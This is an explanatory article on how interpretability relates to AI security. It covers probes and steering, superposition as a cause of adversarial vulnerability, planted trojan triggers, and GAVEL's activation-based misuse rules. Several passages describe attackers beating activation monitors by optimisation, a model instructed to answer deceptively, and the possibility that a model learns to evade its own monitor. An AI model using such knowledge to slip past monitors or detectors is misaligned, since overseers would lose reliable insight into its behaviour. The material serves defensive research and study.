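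A direction that detects a concept very well can still be useless for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, the model had to work a concept into its answers, follow the user's instructions and write fluently. A language model graded each of the three from 0 to 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero.

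| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or instructing the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

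The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but almost the worst for steering. Choosing a different SAE latent for each concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. They chose latents using labelled texts and a measure of each latent's effect on the output, and set the steering strength separately for each latent. This brought SAE steering's performance close to LoRA's, though prompting still did better. The result also fits the idea that detection and control are separate, since they chose latents partly for their effect on the output.

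The two can differ when a probe relies on a spurious correlation. Suppose again that a model refuses when the first number in its activation is above 4. The second number doesn't affect whether the model refuses, but it tends to be high on harmful requests, perhaps because it tracks alarming words. A probe trained to detect refusals might learn the direction (0.1, 0.995), which gives the first number little weight.

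This probe could detect refusals well. It could even pass a steering test, because adding 40 times its direction to the activation (1, 0) raises the first number to 5 and makes the model refuse. But the addition also raises the second number to about 40, which could disrupt anything else that depends on that number.

A third test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour stops. If d has length 1, this means computing

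x' = x − (x·d)d

For a refused request with the activation (5, 6), the result is about (4.35, −0.44). The probe's output is zero, but the first number is still above 4, so the model still refuses. Adding enough of the direction could cause refusals, but the model can refuse without it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can miss information that a model uses. Suppose a model stores the same fact in two numbers and a probe reads only the first. Removing the first number makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read the fact from the second. If the model uses the second number, its behaviour won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the fact. In small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, retrained probes recovered nearly all their accuracy after Jiang had removed the original direction. When Jiang removed directions until no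 linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced their accuracy by less than 3%. The removal test can therefore show that a particular direction isn't a reliable means of control, but not that the model ignores the concept.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to look for the parts of a truth probe that affect behaviour. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and ranked the SAE latents both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

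Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers hadn't used for ranking, at 12% versus 8.5%. Nearly all the changes they examined were from "true" to "false". The answers didn't become more accurate, so even the latents that affected the model's behaviour didn't control its honesty.

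A monitor needs only a reliable correlation, but a developer who wants to use the same detector to block jailbreaks by steering also has to test how steering changes the model's behaviour. Steering in the wrong direction can make the model less safe. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a refusal latent made two models refuse more unsafe prompts, but steering with a random latent made them stop refusing almost entirely.

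## Whether understanding and securing models share methods

Some work on defending models already combines interpretability with attacks. Anthropic's researchers examined their bioweapons classifier, found a spurious latent, and used it to fool the same classifier. CC-Delta is a defence based on the changes jailbreaks cause inside a model. In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued that the studies of interpretability and adversaries are "inseparable". Here, "adversaries" means both inputs that make a model go wrong and anyone who searches for them.

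Casper gave four connections:

1. Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to fool, and networks that are harder to fool tend to be easier to interpret.
2. Interpretability tools can help people design attacks. If an attack works, the tool probably revealed something true about the network.
3. Attacks can themselves reveal what a network has learned.
4. Both fields offer ways to find hidden misbehaviour that ordinary tests don't trigger.

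Anthropic's attack on its own classifier is a good example of the second connection. Support for the fourth initially came mostly from researchers' hopes. Casper pointed out that all 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in a 2020 overview called for interpretability tools or a form of adversarial training. Later audits give the fourth connection mixed support. SAEs helped teams find a hidden objective in one model, but a text-only tool did best in the much broader AuditBench. The other two connections have more experimental support, mostly from work on image classifiers.

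### Robust image classifiers are easier to read

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but makes a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, adding faint noise to an image of a panda made a classifier confidently label it a gibbon. The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, a program looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label.

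In 2019, Tsipras, Engstrom, Madry and colleagues reported that adversarial training also makes networks easier to interpret. The gradient of a network's error shows how the error changes with each pixel of an image. Drawn as a picture, this gradient looks like static for an ordinary network but follows visible parts of the object for an adversarially trained one. Engstrom and colleagues also found it much easier to produce recognisable pictures of what the trained network's internal units respond to. Making networks more interpretable seems to make them more robust, too. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites several techniques developed for interpretability that also improved robustness.

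One likely reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint clues. Suppose a classifier can recognise cats by the shape of their ears, which adds 5 to the "cat" score, or by a faint texture, which adds 0.5. If an attacker can change either contribution by 1, the texture can end up lowering the score, but the ears still add at least 4. The network therefore learns to rely on the ears, which people also use to recognise cats.

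Patterns too faint for people to notice can still help a network classify images. Adversarial training discourages networks from relying on such patterns, which would explain why it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the dog "cat". They trained a new network only on such images. The training labels all looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary images surprisingly well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise cats.

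Casper considers this strong evidence that networks use helpful patterns that people can't recognise. It fits the link between robustness and readability, but it is a problem for interpretability, because a complete account of an ordinary network would have to include patterns nobody can name. But some adversarial examples seem to be plain bugs. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and another network could learn almost nothing from them.

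### How superposition could make a network vulnerable

Superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer dimensions, offers another explanation. Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their tiny networks more than tripled as superposition formed, though they hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, developed the idea at Goodfire. If an attacker shifts several other concepts slightly, the reading for a target concept changes by

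δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + …

where δᵢ is the shift in concept i and εᵢ is the overlap between its direction and the target's (their dot product).

In the pentagon of five concepts in two dimensions, an attacker can shift concepts 2 through 5 by 0.2 each to raise the reading for concept 1 without changing concept 1 itself.

| Concept | Overlap with concept 1 | Attacker's shift | Effect on the reading for concept 1 |
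|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| 5 | 0.31 | +0.2 | +0.06 |

The reading rises by about 0.45, more than twice as much as any single shift. With five dimensions and five perpendicular directions, the reading wouldn't change.

Larger networks have much smaller overlaps but many more of them. Suppose 1,000 other directions each overlap with the target by 0.03, some positively and some negatively, and each concept shifts by 0.01. If the shifts are random, their effects mostly cancel and typically total about 0.01. If an attacker chooses the sign of every shift, the effects total 0.3. A network can learn a negative bias that suppresses a total of 0.01 but not 0.3.

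*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a more extreme case. Suppose a network represents three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero. The network can read any one of the concepts perfectly when it occurs alone. But if all three are equally active, the activation is the same as when none is, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Natural data may almost never contain that combination, but an attacker can search for it.

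### Tests of the superposition explanation

Casper doubted this explanation. A network with more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to exploit, whether or not they overlap. Casper also cited work by Huang and colleagues in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should need more superposition. A commenter replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons could have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape.

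Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, addressed the first objection in small networks whose correct answers they could calculate exactly. They forced the network to keep one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, which suggests that the overlap matters and not just the number of features. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They also derived the best possible attack from the overlaps, and the attacks that a standard search program found pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97).

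The same account could explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the training data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

The evidence is weaker for realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced a ten-class classifier through a two-dimensional layer. Each attack's effects on the classes it wasn't aimed at had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects predicted from the overlaps. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

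If superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used SAEs as a proxy. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

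Bereska and colleagues got a different answer with another measure. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the SAE's total activity, and from that a number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4, but if one latent has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Adversarial training increased F by up to 100% in two-class classifiers and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class ones. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. F depends on the quality of the SAE, but the result makes it hard to argue that networks become robust or readable simply because they have less superposition.

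Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, leaving fewer features to pack together. The setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attacks, with a total size of about 1 or more, could easily overwhelm any of them.

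Little of this work concerns language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, picked pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Steering with one latent made words related to the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. When they built the steering vectors from gradients instead, the effects were roughly ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap, so interference can't be the whole explanation. Interventions based on patterns the two small models shared also shifted the output of much larger Llama and Gemma models. Superposition may well contribute to jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't establish this, because its main experiments measured changes in the next word, not whether a model complied with requests it should refuse.

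### Searching for planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) directly tested Casper's third connection, that attacks can reveal what a network has learned, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults, called trojans, in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared. Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they could check whether a tool had helped someone find the right one.

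| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small pasted image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A visual style | The look of jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| An ordinary object | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Even on images that contained a pasted trigger, most of these tools did not reliably outperform a program that only marks edges. An investigator who already had such images could also look for the trigger without these tools.

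They then tested nine tools that generate images from the network without an example of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people chose correctly no more than 50% of the time on average, and none of the tools worked in general for the visual styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together, although the difference could be due to chance.

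The three best tools all came from research on adversarial attacks. They search for a patch that makes the network give a wrong answer and resembles something a person could recognise. Images generated for the internal neurons most strongly linked to the wrong answer were less helpful than images generated for the answer itself. This is decent evidence that attack methods can help people understand a network, although Casper had worked on all three of the best tools.

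The scores probably overstate how well these tools would work in practice. Networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues think real faults may be much harder to find. A real investigator also doesn't get a list of eight possible answers. The benchmark predates the use of SAEs on large language models, so its results are little help in judging whether SAEs would do better.

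### Writing detection rules for activations

Interpretability researchers can also borrow methods from security. Security teams use programs such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which scans files for malicious software. Both rely on written rules that organisations can share. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules of this kind to a language model's activations.

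Their system first learns to recognise 23 simple concepts, such as making a threat, taxation, or telling someone to click on something. For each one, the researchers collected a few hundred short texts and had the model revise them while thinking about the concept. They saved the outputs of its attention layers and trained a small classifier to recognise the concepts token by token. Several concepts can be present at once. A rule then combines them with AND, OR and NOT:

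| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Tax scam | Threatening AND taxation |
| Racist content | Creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics |

Suppose a model posing as a tax official mentions unpaid tax in its second message and threatens the victim with arrest in its fifth. The system records which concepts have appeared in the conversation, so the threat triggers the tax scam rule. A normal conversation about a tax return contains only one of the two concepts and doesn't trigger the rule. The operator can also see which concepts and words caused an alarm. Writing a new rule from existing concepts requires no training, but adding a new concept does.

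For rules that require several concepts, the system can also calculate a score by taking the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities, so that a high probability for one concept can't make up for a very low probability for another. If "threatening" has a probability of 0.99 and "taxation" 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is only about 0.1.

In tests of nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a small open model, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, against 0.97 for a classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse. The classifier wrongly flagged an average of 7% of harmless conversations about related subjects, and 35% of those related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged at most 2% in any category. GAVEL's training texts were in English, but it also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, with recall between 86% and 98% on four kinds of misuse. It added less than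 1% to the model's running time.

Other results in the paper are less favorable. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, so an operator would need a second check behind it. An appendix gives false positive rates of 14% for online shopping scams and 9% for racism, while the main results list zero for both. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations, which may have made the test easier than real traffic. GAVEL's accuracy also depends on how its rules are worded. The rule for election propaganda, for example, would presumably flag a student who asks for help with an essay about an election.

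GAVEL detected disguised misuse better than a text monitor did. GPT-4, told what to look for, did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. When the researchers padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's recall fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect that an attacker would find it hard to carry out a scam without activating the concepts that make it a scam. They leave attacks aimed at those concepts to future work, so GAVEL hasn't been tested against the kind of deliberate evasion that attackers try on Snort and YARA rules every day.

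### Typical inputs and determined attackers

The main objection to treating interpretability and security as one field is that interpretability researchers usually describe what a model does on typical text, without testing it against an attacker. They might check that a latent fires on the right passages in a large sample, or that steering has the expected effect on most prompts. A security engineer has to assume that someone will search for the exceptions.

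A detector that misses only 1% of attacks is an excellent description of the model. But if an attacker can try 200 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure could do even better. Attackers have defeated activation monitors by optimising against them. Bereska (2024) also warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* that knowledge of a model's features can help attackers as well as defenders.

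Gorton and Lewis describe a similar difference in how networks learn. They suggest thinking of ordinary training as keeping interference low on average and adversarial training as keeping it low in the worst case. A researcher can study an ordinarily trained network thoroughly on normal data and still not know how it behaves on inputs designed to break it.

The objection matters less when nobody is attacking. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's description of the model only had to be good enough to lead researchers to the faulty training examples. Monitoring a model for its own misbehaviour is an intermediate case, because the model may never try to evade the monitor unless training teaches it to.

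### Shared data, tools and standards of proof

How far Casper's claim holds depends on what the two fields are supposed to share. They clearly share data. Google DeepMind trained its probes on the harmful requests in HarmBench, and Anthropic tested its probes on saved attacks. Interpretability has also improved such data, for instance by revealing that question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones.

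Understanding and securing models share some tools. Attackers can use gradients to guide their changes to an image, and OpenAI used gradients to find the latents behind a bad answer. Tools from attack research performed best on the trojan benchmark, and GAVEL's rules come from network security. But the overlap is smaller in the systems companies run, since Anthropic's and Google's probes work without anyone interpreting them.

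The evidence doesn't support using the same standard of proof for understanding models and securing them. An explanation of a latent can be useful despite exceptions, but a single exception that an attacker can find again may defeat a defence. Casper's idea of judging interpretability tools by the attacks they make possible would narrow this gap, since a successful attack confirms that the tool found something the network uses. It wouldn't help show that a defence is secure, which requires sustained attempts to break it. Bounty hunters have made such attempts on Anthropic's jailbreak detectors, but GAVEL and CC-Delta have no comparable record.
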